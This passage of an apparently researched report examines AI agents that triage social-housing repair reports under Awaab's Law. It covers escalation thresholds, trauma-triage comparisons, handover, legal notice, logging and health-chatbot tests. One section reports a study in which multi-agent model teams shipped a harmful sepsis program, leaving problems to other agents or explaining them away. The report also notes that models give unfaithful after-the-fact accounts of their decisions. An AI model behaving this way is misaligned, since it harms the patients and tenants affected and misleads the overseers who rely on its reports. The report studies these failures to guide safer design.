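Questions about the household are more intrusive than questions about a pipe. A tenant may not want to tell a chatbot about a pregnancy or a mental health condition. Some may also worry that the landlord will use their answers to find out, for example, that a partner has moved in. MHCLG noted in its 2025 draft guidance that data protection law places special restrictions on collecting and recording health data.

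Landlords can't avoid the subject of the occupier's health, however, because under Awaab's Law they are judged partly on what they ought to have known about it. A reasonable approach is for the agent to explain why it is asking, ask only about conditions that matter for the hazard, and let the tenant decline. It should not treat a refusal as proof that nobody is at risk. For most reports it would be enough to record "child, breathing condition", without the medical history.

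The landlord could also promise not to use the answers to enforce the tenancy. This would probably make tenants more open about who lives in the home, but only if the landlord kept housing officers from searching the conversations for unauthorised occupants.

### What photographs add and miss

Photographs are often the quickest way to find out how far mould has spread or whether a crack runs through a wall. They also help tenants who don't have the words to describe a problem. In one example from the 2025 draft guidance, a tenant sends a video of a broken front-door lock. The landlord treats the fault as an emergency and arranges a same-day repair because the house faces a busy road and two young children live there. To make that decision, the landlord needed to know about the children as well as the lock.

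A photograph can't show a smell, a cough or mould behind a wardrobe, and the tenant may have wiped the wall before taking it. In another example in the draft, a landlord investigates remotely and finds no hazard. The tenant asks for a visit, and five days later an inspector finds a significant hazard. A photograph that looks bad is a good reason to raise a report's priority, but one that looks harmless should not lower it.

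The agent should also consider whether taking the picture would put the tenant in danger. It should never ask for a close-up of a sparking socket or a photograph from underneath a sagging ceiling. Some tenants can't take or send photographs, so a missing picture shouldn't delay the report.

### What sensors add and miss

Some landlords install sensors that measure conditions such as temperature and humidity. MHCLG's draft guidance described them as a useful way to monitor the factors that increase the risk of damp and mould. They can reveal a problem that nobody has reported, or show that a bedroom has been cold for weeks when the tenant mentions only last night.

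A sensor measures conditions only where it is installed. One in the hallway may give normal readings while mould grows behind a child's bed, and a humidity sensor can't detect exposed wiring or a broken stair. The agent should not reject a report because the readings look normal. A low temperature may mean that the heating has failed or that the tenant can't afford to use it, so the agent needs to ask which.

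Collecting readings could also make a landlord responsible for knowing more. The Housing Ombudsman considers the information a landlord had about the property's condition when it became aware of a potential hazard. If a sensor had recorded high humidity for two months and nobody had looked at the data, the landlord might struggle to argue that the tenant's message was its first warning.

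## Setting the threshold for escalation

Even after asking good questions, an agent often can't be sure whether a hazard is real. The tenant with the musty bedroom might have said that her son coughed a few times in September and seems fine now. The agent then has to decide how likely a hazard must be before it escalates the report.

### The basic rule

The threshold depends on how much harm each of the two possible errors causes. C_false is the harm from a false alarm, which includes what the landlord spends and what other tenants lose when the agent escalates a report that could have waited. C_miss is the harm from a miss, which is the extra harm caused when a real hazard gets a routine response.

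If p is the probability that the hazard is real, escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not escalating has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalating is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

Escalate when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose an unnecessary evening visit costs £100 and a missed hazard costs 200 times as much, or £20,000. The agent should then escalate when the chance of a real hazard is above 100 / 20,100, or about 0.5%. If a report has a 2% chance of being a real hazard, leaving it has an expected cost of £400 and escalating it costs £98, so the agent should escalate. If the chance is only 0.1%, leaving it costs £20 and escalating it costs about £100, so an ordinary appointment is better.

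An agent that follows this rule will usually be wrong when it escalates a borderline report, and the landlord shouldn't treat that as a fault. Escalating only when a hazard is more likely than not would make sense only if a wasted visit were as bad as a missed gas leak.

### Why the costs are hard to state

The £20,000 is an invented figure, and the threshold changes a lot with it.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold |
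|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 200 times | 0.5% |
| 2,000 times | 0.05% |

Failing to escalate a hazard might lead to two more weeks of coughing or a death from carbon monoxide, so one threshold can't suit every hazard. The landlord also has to estimate how much of the harm a faster response would prevent, which is difficult even after the event.

The landlord pays for the visit, but the tenant suffers most of the harm from a missed hazard. A landlord that counted only its own costs would therefore set the threshold far too high. After the ceiling collapse described earlier, L&Q offered the tenant £120. If that were the whole cost of a miss and a visit cost £100, the landlord would escalate only above a 45% chance of a hazard. Even if a miss cost the £3,000 that the Housing Ombudsman ordered, the threshold would be about 3%.

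Health economists have much better data, but their answers still change with how much decision-makers will pay for better health. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) models the checklists that paramedics use to decide which patients should go to a major trauma centre, a hospital that specialises in severe injuries. Decision-makers in England normally pay up to £20,000 or £30,000 for an extra year of life in full health. Near the lower figure, the best-value checklist identified only 28.4% of severely injured patients, while a different checklist, which identified 87.5%, was the best value near the higher figure.

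A landlord may find it easier to decide how many unnecessary visits it would accept to catch one real hazard. Accepting 200 gives the 0.5% threshold. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) presents its results in this form. One of its checklists was the best choice for anyone willing to accept between 6 and 16 false alarms for each true case, or thresholds of about 14% to 6%.

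### When there are more alerts than staff can handle

Suppose a large landlord receives 10,000 repair reports a month and 2% of them are urgent. Its agent escalates 95% of the urgent reports (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unescalated (its specificity).

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not urgent | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,170 | 8,830 | 10,000 |

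The agent misses 10 urgent reports, but only 190 of its 1,170 alerts are real, or about one in six. Most alerts are false because non-urgent reports are far more common than urgent ones. The 2% share of urgent reports is an assumption, though a low figure is plausible. Inside Housing's *Awaab's Law* (2026) reports that the landlord Plus Dane had 570 open cases under Awaab's Law in late November 2026 and had identified 12 significant hazards since April. The two numbers cover different periods, so they don't give a rate.

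Rarer hazards produce far more false alarms per real case. If one report in 10,000 involved carbon monoxide, an agent with the same specificity would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. It would need a more specific trigger, such as a fuel-burning appliance together with headaches.

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent is still well worth using. Its errors are as bad as 2,980 false alarms, compared with 9,800 for escalating everything and 40,000 for escalating nothing. A more cautious setting might catch 198 of the urgent reports but raise 2,940 false alarms. That would be 245 extra false alarms for each extra hazard caught, which is more than the 200 the landlord was willing to accept.

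These calculations assume that staff deal with every alert in time. The agent raises about 39 alerts a day, so if staff can check only 30, about 270 a month will have to wait. If staff can't tell which alerts are real, those 270 will include about 44 real hazards, more than four times as many as the agent missed. The landlord's figures would still count all 44 as escalated.

Repeated false alarms also tend to make people respond more slowly or dismiss alerts without checking properly, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. If staff wrongly dismissed one real alert in ten, they would add 19 misses to the agent's 10. Trauma hospitals have a similar problem with resources, and *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system* warns that calling out a full trauma team can harm the care of other patients if the hospital doesn't get the balance right.

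A false alarm therefore does more harm when staff are busier. On a quiet afternoon it might take only one phone call, but on a freezing night it could delay the only electrician on call in reaching a house with live wires. Under the formula, the landlord should raise the threshold on the busy night. But the law gives the landlord little room to do this, because staffing doesn't count in judging what a reasonable landlord would do. It would be safer to choose the threshold first, then hire enough people to handle the alerts it produces or find a cheaper way to check them.

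### What landlords did in the first year

In Verian's Test and Learn study for MHCLG, landlords had a legal deadline but no clear threshold, and they over-escalated partly because they feared breaking the law. They also found the line between emergency and significant hazards subjective, and weren't always sure when the time limits started.

Categorising reports cautiously doesn't make up for missing information, such as the household vulnerabilities that landlords sometimes overlooked at first contact. If an agent isn't told that a baby sleeps in a mouldy room, it will rate a serious hazard as unlikely, and the landlord would have to escalate nearly every mould report to catch that one. Asking who lives in the home would catch it with far fewer false alarms.

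Landlords also reported shortages of surveyors and specialist trades, and said they often took money and staff from planned maintenance to meet the deadlines. If that continues, it could create more hazards later. Tenants said landlords often dealt quickly with gas leaks and floods, but damp and mould cases frequently took weeks or months.

Because the study is qualitative, it can't show how many of the emergencies were unnecessary, or whether they delayed anyone else's repair.

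More recent evidence suggests that landlords still fail to recognise hazards. *Awaab's Law insight report* (Smith, 2026) summarises the Housing Ombudsman's earliest decisions under the law. The landlord could not show that it had met the requirements in 78% of cases, and it had met them all in only 7%. These disputes were serious enough to reach the Ombudsman, and poor records explain some of the failures. The Ombudsman still concluded that landlords need to help staff recognise when the law applies.

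### Three ways to set the threshold

The simplest policy, escalating whenever there is any doubt, would send nearly all 10,000 reports to staff, who would then have to do the triage without the agent's help. Almost any report leaves some doubt, since even a dripping tap could be wetting a socket in the cupboard below. The argument for the policy is that nobody knows the true probabilities, and a wasted visit is trivial compared with a child's death. The law also sets a low bar, since Shelter explains that a landlord must carry out an emergency investigation once it has reasonable grounds, which is much less than certainty.

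A landlord could instead set thresholds using a calibrated model. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the reports it gives a 2% chance of being urgent turn out to be urgent. The landlord can then set a very low threshold for carbon monoxide and a higher one for a loose slab, and explain both choices to a tenant or a court. The landlord can also estimate the downsides of changing a threshold before doing so.

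This approach needs probabilities that the landlord can trust, but a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how often it is right. Checking the probabilities is also slow. To find even 10 hazards among reports with a 0.5% chance of being urgent, someone would have to follow up about 2,000 reports, including ones the agent had treated as routine. Every policy leads to some misses, including "escalate on any doubt" once the queue is long enough, but some people will still object to a policy that accepts a known number of them.

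The third option is to use fixed rules for certain hazards and judgement for the rest. Trauma hospitals already work this way. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) lists eight criteria for calling out the full trauma team. Seven are specific, such as a gunshot wound to the chest or an adult's blood pressure below 90. The eighth is the emergency physician's discretion, which lets the physician call the team when none of the seven is met, but not hold it back when one is.

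A repairs agent could have similar rules for faults that are urgent in any household, such as a smell of gas or water near live electrics. These rules are easy to test, and a tenant's writing style shouldn't affect them once the agent has identified the facts. The agent would use judgement for mould, cold and fall hazards, where the risk depends more on who lives in the home. MHCLG's triage guidance allows this because it tells landlords to keep exercising professional judgement.

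The main objection to fixed rules is that they can be badly chosen or become outdated. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* examined 2,508 patients at one hospital. One group of criteria concerned how the injury happened rather than the patient's condition, and only nine of the 333 patients it brought in were severely injured. One weak rule, such as escalating any mention of water, could similarly overwhelm a repairs desk with false alarms.

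Improvements can also fade. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured patients before and after a large trauma system adopted new guidelines. Under-triage fell by 15.2% immediately, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years.

Fixed rules combined with the agent's judgement are probably the best choice for most landlords for now. They don't depend on precise probabilities for the most dangerous faults, and they keep the number of alerts manageable. As in the trauma standard, the agent's judgement should only raise the urgency set by a rule, never lower it. For faults that no rule covers, the landlord can use the formula as a rough guide and should set the threshold low.

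### Responses between routine and emergency

Besides the two choices discussed so far, a landlord can give the agent others that cost less than an emergency visit. The most useful is probably a same-day call from someone trained to recognise hazards. They can ask the tenant to describe the crack again, look at it on video, and hear whether a child is coughing. Landlords in the Test and Learn study said they were already using video more to diagnose problems.

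A cheaper check justifies a lower threshold. If a call costs £10 and a miss still costs £20,000, a call is worth making when the chance of a hazard exceeds about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The actual threshold would be slightly higher because the caller won't recognise every hazard.

Suppose the landlord rang all 1,170 tenants whose reports the agent had escalated. If the callers ruled out 80% of the false alarms but also five real hazards, 381 reports would go on to an emergency visit, and nearly half of those would be real. Missed hazards would rise from 10 to 15. The landlord could use some of the time it saved to ring tenants whose reports fell just below the old threshold, and might find some of the original 10.

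If a tenant smells gas or sees sparks, waiting for a call is dangerous, so these reports should go straight to the emergency response. A same-day call suits a slow leak well away from electrics, or a patch of mould in a home where nobody seems to be ill. It might also suit a crack that the tenant thinks has grown, provided everyone can stay away from it.

The call doesn't pause the legal deadline, so if the report may be an emergency, the call must come early enough for a visit within the 24 hours. The landlord also needs a rule that raises the report's priority if the tenant hasn't answered by a set time. Otherwise, reports will wait on the same-day list as they would in any other queue.

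Other intermediate responses include delivering a heater while the tenant waits for a boiler engineer, or sending a message that evening to ask whether the leak has stopped. These reduce the harm when the agent underestimates a problem, as well as the resources wasted on a false alarm.

Trauma hospitals also have levels of response. The American College of Surgeons standard normally requires the surgeon to reach the patient within 15 minutes of arrival in the highest-level cases at major centres. Each hospital sets its own response time for the lower levels. Extra levels help only if the criteria separate the cases well. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* reports that, at a Stockholm hospital that was not a trauma centre, 19% of patients who triggered the top level were severely injured, compared with 12% at the level below. The hospital under-triaged 98% of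 its severely injured patients despite having two levels.

### How many errors trauma care tolerates

Landlords have no official limit for missed hazards or false alarms, so trauma care is a useful comparison. The American Association for the Surgery of Trauma explains that the American criteria for calling a trauma team deliberately include patients who won't need one, to avoid missing those who do. Researchers most often cite the American College of Surgeons' limits of 5% for under-triage and 35% for over-triage. The Dutch limit for under-triage is 10%, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*.

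The college's current standards require every trauma centre to review its over-triage and under-triage rates, but the requirement doesn't include numerical limits, contrary to what the citations suggest. The percentages usually cited come from the college's other recommendations, and researchers disagree about what they are percentages of.

Fuller and colleagues give the American target as 65–75% specificity and 95% sensitivity, which means missing no more than 5% of severely injured patients. According to the Stockholm study, however, the college divides the misses by all patients who didn't trigger the top response. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* measures over-triage as the share of trauma calls that were unnecessary and cites 25–50% as acceptable. The table applies each method to the repairs agent.

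| Method | Result for the repairs agent | American limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misses as a share of urgent reports | 10 of 200, or 5% | 5% |
| Misses as a share of reports not escalated | 10 of 8,830, or 0.1% | 5% |
| False alarms as a share of non-urgent reports | 980 of 9,800, or 10% | 25–35% |
| False alarms as a share of alerts | 980 of 1,170, or 84% | 25–50% |

The same agent easily meets one over-triage limit and badly fails the other. The second method in the table is particularly unsuitable for repairs because an agent that never escalated anything would miss 200 of 10,000 reports, or 2%, and would pass. A landlord should therefore ask any supplier quoting a "miss rate" which total the supplier divided by, and insist on seeing the share of urgent reports that the agent missed.

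Few trauma systems come close to these limits. According to the Taipei study, no trauma system in which all hospitals take part has met the under-triage limits while keeping over-triage acceptable. The Norwegian criteria produced 81.1% over-triage and 11.5% under-triage. Fuller and colleagues tested 22 checklists on 2,607 patients from four English regions, where about 3.1% of injured patients had major trauma. The most sensitive checklist caught 72% of the serious cases. The one they considered best value caught 37%, and about one in six of its alerts was real, the same proportion as for the repairs agent.

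Fuller and colleagues argue that the American targets are not cost-effective, and that trauma services should put more weight on avoiding false alarms. That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to housing. A patient whom paramedics under-triage still goes to a hospital, where doctors can spot the mistake and arrange a transfer, but a tenant whose report the agent under-escalates may see nobody for weeks. A false alarm also costs a landlord much less than it costs a trauma service, if the landlord's first response is a phone call. Many urgent repair problems are less deadly than major trauma, which makes missing them less harmful, but a landlord that can check reports cheaply should still aim for a much lower miss rate than that of the English trauma checklists.

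## Handing the case to a person or an emergency service

Escalating a report helps only if someone acts on it. Rochdale Boroughwide Housing received the health visitor's letter about Awaab's flat twice, and it never reached the repairs department. An AI triage agent adds another risk, because it can assure a tenant that help is on the way when nobody has agreed to come.

### The steps, and how each can fail

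In its guide to Awaab's Law, the law firm Birketts (2025) tells landlords to escalate an emergency immediately to the emergency team or contractor and to give the tenant safety advice by phone or message. An AI agent needs more steps because, unlike a call handler, it may not detect that nobody has picked up the phone.

| Step | What the agent should do | How the tenant could wrongly believe help is coming |
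|---|---|---|
| Safety advice | Explain how to stay safe now, and check that the tenant can do it | The advice ends "keep out until we arrive", but nobody has arranged a visit |
| Emergency number | Tell the tenant to ring 999 or the gas emergency line, and make clear that the agent has not rung it | The tenant thinks the agent has already made the call |
| Transfer | Send a short summary to a named person on duty | The summary goes to a shared inbox that nobody opens until Monday |
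| Confirmation | Wait for that person to accept the case | The system shows "delivered", and the agent treats this as acceptance |
| Fallback | Try a second person, then a manager | The call goes to voicemail, but the case stays marked "escalated" |
| Next-steps message | Say who will come, when, and what to do if things get worse | The contractor cancels later and nobody tells the tenant |

Misunderstandings about who should ring the emergency number are probably the most dangerous. In its 2025 draft guidance, MHCLG said tenants or landlords should ring the gas emergency line about a leak, so each could assume the other had done it. After telling the tenant to ring, the agent should alert a staff member, who can check within minutes that the tenant got through and ring the line if not.

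The agent should also keep the repair report open after the tenant has rung an emergency service. A gas engineer may make the supply safe but leave the household without heating, and an ambulance crew won't remove mould.

### What to put in the summary

Suppose a tenant reports at 7.12pm on a Friday that water is dripping through the kitchen light. The agent's summary might read:

> **Ring now.** The tenant's mother is 82 and uses an electric oxygen machine, and the power is off. Water is coming through the kitchen light, and the electrics have tripped twice. The tenant has turned off the power at the fuse board and is keeping out of the kitchen. We don't know whether the mother has a backup oxygen supply or whether the flat above is still leaking. The repair records list a leak in the same place, with the job marked complete on 3 December. A plumber and an electrician are also needed tonight.

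The usual safety advice has stopped the oxygen machine and created a second emergency. Neither a fault code for a leaking ceiling nor a long transcript that mentioned the machine halfway down would make that clear. Hospitals often use a similar format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation).

The "not known" entry matters because staff can mistake an empty box for a reassuring answer. If the agent never asked about health, the summary should say so, and staff should be able to open the tenant's original messages.

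### Getting someone to accept the case

The person on duty should accept the case by choosing what to do next and when, since it is easy to dismiss a notification without reading it. The landlord also needs to set a time limit for each kind of danger. The limit might be two minutes for a case involving an oxygen machine and 30 minutes for a slow leak away from the electrics. If the person on duty hasn't accepted the case by then, the agent would try the next person.

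If nobody on the list answers, the agent should tell the tenant so. It could write, "I haven't reached anyone yet and I'm still trying. If your mother struggles to breathe, ring 999 straight away." This is less comforting than "your report has been escalated", but it lets the tenant decide whether to find help elsewhere.

The tenants Verian interviewed for MHCLG would often accept some delay if they could see progress and trusted what the landlord told them. They were most dissatisfied when a case stalled after the first response or when nobody updated them, and many found it stressful to have no single point of contact. The next-steps message should therefore include a contact's name and a phone number that reaches a person.

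Under *The Hazards in Social Housing (Prescribed Requirements) (England) Regulations 2025*, the landlord must take reasonable steps to keep the tenant informed about required work, and must tell them when it is finished. If the landlord can't make the home safe in time and the household may still be there, the landlord must also give them written advice on reducing the risk. If nothing the household does could make it tolerable to stay, the landlord must say so in that advice. The agent's first few lines of safety advice are unlikely to meet this requirement.

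The regulations treat an electronic document as given when the landlord sends it, so a landlord could meet the duty with a message the tenant never sees. If a message concerns immediate safety and the tenant doesn't reply, someone should phone the tenant.

### When several agents share the work

A landlord might use one AI agent to take the report, another to classify it and a third to book the repair. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave less safely when they divide a job this way.

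In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test group of 100 would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

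The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. For two less capable models, the difference was about one and five points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A landlord therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

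Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program or notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some left the problem to another agent or explained it away. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to about four once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. The link was weaker in the news task.

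The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was responsible did not reliably help either, nor did requiring agents to pass their concerns to the manager.

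These agents were writing software rather than handling live reports, and all the models were Anthropic's, so the effect on a repairs service could be larger or smaller. But the same failure could easily happen there. For example, a tenant mentions a faulty boiler and headaches, and the intake agent records both. The classifier receives only the fault code and marks the job routine, so the booking agent offers an engineer next Tuesday. No agent has checked whether the family is safe tonight, even though each did its task correctly.

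A landlord that splits the work among several agents should give one of them the whole conversation and the authority to raise the priority or stop a booking. It should also put a named member of staff in charge of the whole process. A rule that agents must "flag any concerns" is probably too weak, because it doesn't require them to look for any.

### Whether a message to software starts the clock

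The legal deadlines start when the landlord becomes aware of a potential hazard, but the 2025 regulations, in their original form, don't define "becomes aware". This matters if a message reporting a hazard is in the system but no member of staff has read it.

Suppose a tenant writes at 11.40pm on a Friday that a socket has gone brown and smells hot, and the agent wrongly files the report as routine. A staff member reads it at 9am on Monday and recognises the danger. The 24 hours ended at 11.40pm on Saturday if the landlord became aware through its software, but they run until 9am on Tuesday if awareness requires a person. For a significant hazard, the same delay would move the investigation deadline by only one working day.

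Official guidance has mostly discussed people. Under MHCLG's draft, telling the landlord's own employees, a managing agent or a council officer from another department was likely to make the landlord aware. For an independent contractor, this depended on whether the contractor was legally acting as the landlord's agent. BPCA, the pest control trade body, warns its members that the time limits may start when they notice a problem rather than when they report it. The law firm Anthony Collins makes a similar point in its summary of the Phase 2 guidance.

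There is a good argument that a chatbot message should also start the landlord's deadlines. The landlord chose the software and invited tenants to use it, so a tenant who writes to it has reported the hazard where the landlord asked. It would be odd if mentioning damp to a passing maintenance officer started the deadlines but using the official reporting service didn't. If chatbot messages didn't count, a landlord could also postpone its deadlines by leaving the messages unread.

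The emergency rule's wording gives this argument some support. For the rule to apply, the landlord must be aware of an "issue of concern" and have "reasonable grounds to believe" there is an emergency. Cornerstone Barristers' *What will Awaab's Law mean in practice?* assumes that the concern can be the tenant's. Reasonable grounds depend on the evidence the landlord has, so a report of a hot, brown socket could provide them even if nobody concluded that there was an emergency. MHCLG also accepted in its draft that environmental monitoring systems "may notify landlords of potential hazards", depending on how landlords use them.

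A landlord could argue that a report read only by software did not make it aware of the hazard, because awareness normally means a person's knowledge. The regulations require awareness as well as reasonable grounds, so evidence on a server may not be enough. Software is not an employee, and it can't be the landlord's agent in the way a contractor can because it isn't a legal person. MHCLG's draft also warned that social media might be an unsuitable way to report hazards, which suggests that not every message sent to a landlord makes it aware of one.

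As of early December 2026, no court or Housing Ombudsman decision appears to have settled whether a tenant's message to an AI agent counts as notice to the landlord before anyone reads it. The case that it does seems stronger, particularly when the landlord has told tenants to report repairs through the agent. The Housing Ombudsman asks when the landlord received notice, which is closer to when a message arrives than to when someone reads it.

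It is safest to count time from the tenant's first message that describes a possible hazard. A notice in the chat window saying messages are not reports would probably not protect the landlord, because the regulations cancel any term in the tenancy or a related agreement meant to limit these duties.

### What the Housing Ombudsman examines, and what to log

When a tenant complains, the Housing Ombudsman considers whether the landlord recognised the report as a potential hazard under Awaab's Law, recorded it, assessed it promptly and put it in the right category. Landlords should be able to set out how they interpret terms such as "significant risk of harm". A landlord that left this interpretation to a language model, with no written criteria, would have little evidence to show the Ombudsman.

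The Housing Ombudsman can consider online logs as evidence, so a chat transcript could help either the tenant or the landlord. The Ombudsman is likely to find a record-keeping failure if the records give reasonable grounds to suspect an emergency but don't show whether the landlord assessed it. A landlord could face that finding if it saved the tenant's messages but not the AI agent's decision.

The Ombudsman doesn't publish a list of what an AI agent must record, but its questions suggest one.

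| What the Ombudsman may ask | What the agent should log |
|---|---|
| When did the landlord receive the report? | The tenant's original messages and photographs, with times |
| What did it know? | The questions, the answers and any refusals, with the records the agent found |
| What ought it to have known? | Questions the agent skipped and records it could not open |
| Did it use the right criteria? | The facts and rule behind the category, with the version of the model and the rules |
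| Did it act promptly? | The safety advice, each attempted handover, and who accepted the case and when |
| Why did the priority change? | The old and new priority, who changed it and the reason |

The agent should save the facts and the rule it used when it makes the decision. A language model asked months later why it chose a category can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it made the decision.

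The log should continue after the job goes to a contractor, because the Ombudsman doesn't accept contractor delay as a reason for missing a deadline. The Ombudsman also checks whether the landlord had systems to keep contractors on time. Those systems may have to work at night and at weekends.

Tenants in England normally have six years to sue a landlord who breaks a term of their tenancy. Deleting conversations after 90 days, as Islington does, could remove the landlord's best evidence as well as the tenant's. But the conversations contain health information, so keeping all of them for six years would be excessive. A landlord could keep the full record for possible hazards, restrict who can open it, and delete conversations about minor repairs, such as dripping taps, much sooner.

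### Data protection and automated decisions

UK data protection law has special rules for significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly serious way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed these rules, so organisations can now automate most such decisions if they tell the people affected about them and let those people comment, challenge the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

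The Act kept a stricter rule for decisions based even partly on sensitive information, including health data. Software can make these decisions alone only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of their data, or if there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

The Act doesn't mention repairs, but assigning a category that determines whether a child with asthma waits one day or ten working days is probably a significant decision. Relying on consent would be awkward, since a tenant can't simply consent on behalf of a lodger or an elderly mother. A frightened tenant also shouldn't have to read a consent form before getting help.

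The agent passes urgent cases to a person, who decides what to do. The legal risk is greater when the agent is told about someone's health but leaves the report as routine, because staff may never look at it. The landlord can reduce this risk by having someone review these reports before the category becomes final.

For the review to be meaningful, staff need to see what the tenant wrote and be free to change the category. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports a month, the agent left 8,830 unescalated. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 147 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Reviewing only the reports that involve health information or a possible hazard would take much less time and let staff spend longer on each one.

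### When the tenant reports a change

When a tenant reports a material change, the landlord must assess the hazard again. Under MHCLG's draft guidance, new symptoms that "may be associated with the hazard" counted as a material change, so a tenant doesn't have to prove that mould caused a cough. These changes can be hard for an agent to catch because tenants often mention them in passing.

Suppose a parent reports mould behind a cot on Monday 11 January 2027 and says the baby is well. The landlord treats the mould as a significant hazard and books an investigation for the last permitted day, 25 January. At 8pm on Tuesday 19 January, the parent replies to an appointment reminder, "25th is fine, she's got a bit of a chest now." The next deadline depends on how the software handles that reply.

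| What the software does | Investigation due |
|---|---|
| Treats the reply as confirming the appointment | Monday 25 January |
| Restarts the ten working days automatically | Tuesday 2 February |
| Assesses the report again and finds a possible emergency | 8pm, Wednesday 20 January |

Restarting the clock automatically gives the worst result, because the landlord gets an extra week after the baby becomes ill. The regulations do not appear to cancel the original time limit when a tenant reports a change before it expires. The software should therefore keep whichever deadline comes first.

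The Housing Ombudsman, in its guidance on problems that began before Awaab's Law, includes a change in the household's circumstances among the things that can put a landlord on notice again. A newborn coming home to a damp flat should therefore prompt a new assessment, even if the mould looks the same.

An agent should check every message about an open hazard, including replies about appointments, for signs that the hazard has changed. Reminders could also include the question "Has anything got worse, or has anyone felt unwell?" If the answer is yes, the agent should reassess the hazard and alert whoever is handling the case. If the tenant says the mould looks better, the agent can pass that on, but a person should decide whether to lower the priority.

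## What tests of health chatbots show about missed emergencies

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how often AI misses hazards in tenants' repair reports. The closest evidence comes from tests of how well chatbots recognise medical emergencies.

### The nearest tests on buildings

*Influence of Pre-Processing Methods on the Automatic Priority Prediction* (D'Orazio, Bernardini and Di Giuseppe, 2024) tested software for prioritising maintenance requests, using requests from 23 buildings at an Italian university. Annotators scored 150 of the requests by repeatedly picking the most and least urgent from sets of four. Older kinds of machine-learning model predicted the scores better with two priority levels than with four. The buildings held classrooms, laboratories and offices, so priority never depended on who slept in a room.

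*Opportunities and Challenges of Applying Large Language Models in Building Energy Efficiency* (2023) describes another campus model that predicted priority with 88% accuracy. That figure is weak evidence of safety, because software that labeled every report routine would also be right most of the time.

*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) shows that a classifier with high overall accuracy can still miss many urgent cases. It compared three classifiers on invented descriptions of symptoms. The most accurate was right 96.4% of the time but found only 59% of the urgent cases, while the least accurate was right 81.0% of the time and found 87% of them.

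Tests of health chatbots are more useful because they usually report missed emergencies separately. The task is also similar to triaging repair reports, since a member of the public describes a problem in ordinary words and the software judges how urgent it is. Most of these tests use vignettes, which are short written cases with an agreed correct urgency.

### ChatGPT Health and two missed illnesses

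OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood test results. They also varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. This produced 960 responses.

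ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three doctors set the correct answers using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency for 51.6% of emergencies and too high a level for 64.8% of cases suited to home care.

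The first figure represents 33 misses in 64 responses about only two illnesses. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for the other five. The researchers separately tested a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. Counting all six illnesses together gives a miss rate of 17%.

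The study therefore shows that ChatGPT Health caught textbook emergencies but often missed one that was getting worse less dramatically, not that it misses half of all emergencies. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In several of the responses that Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce, ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A repairs agent could make the same mistake with a report of a failing boiler and a headache if it treated a silent carbon monoxide alarm as reassuring.

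In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when a remark played down the symptoms and in 3.3% without one. Such remarks had no significant effect on clear urgent cases, and neither did race, gender or obstacles to care. Tenants may well make similar remarks, such as "my husband says it's only condensation".

Extra detail in a prompt could also stop a chatbot from giving a warning. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, a crisis message appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none when it also included test results that had little to do with the danger.

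OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continually updates the model.

### How much the answer format changes the result

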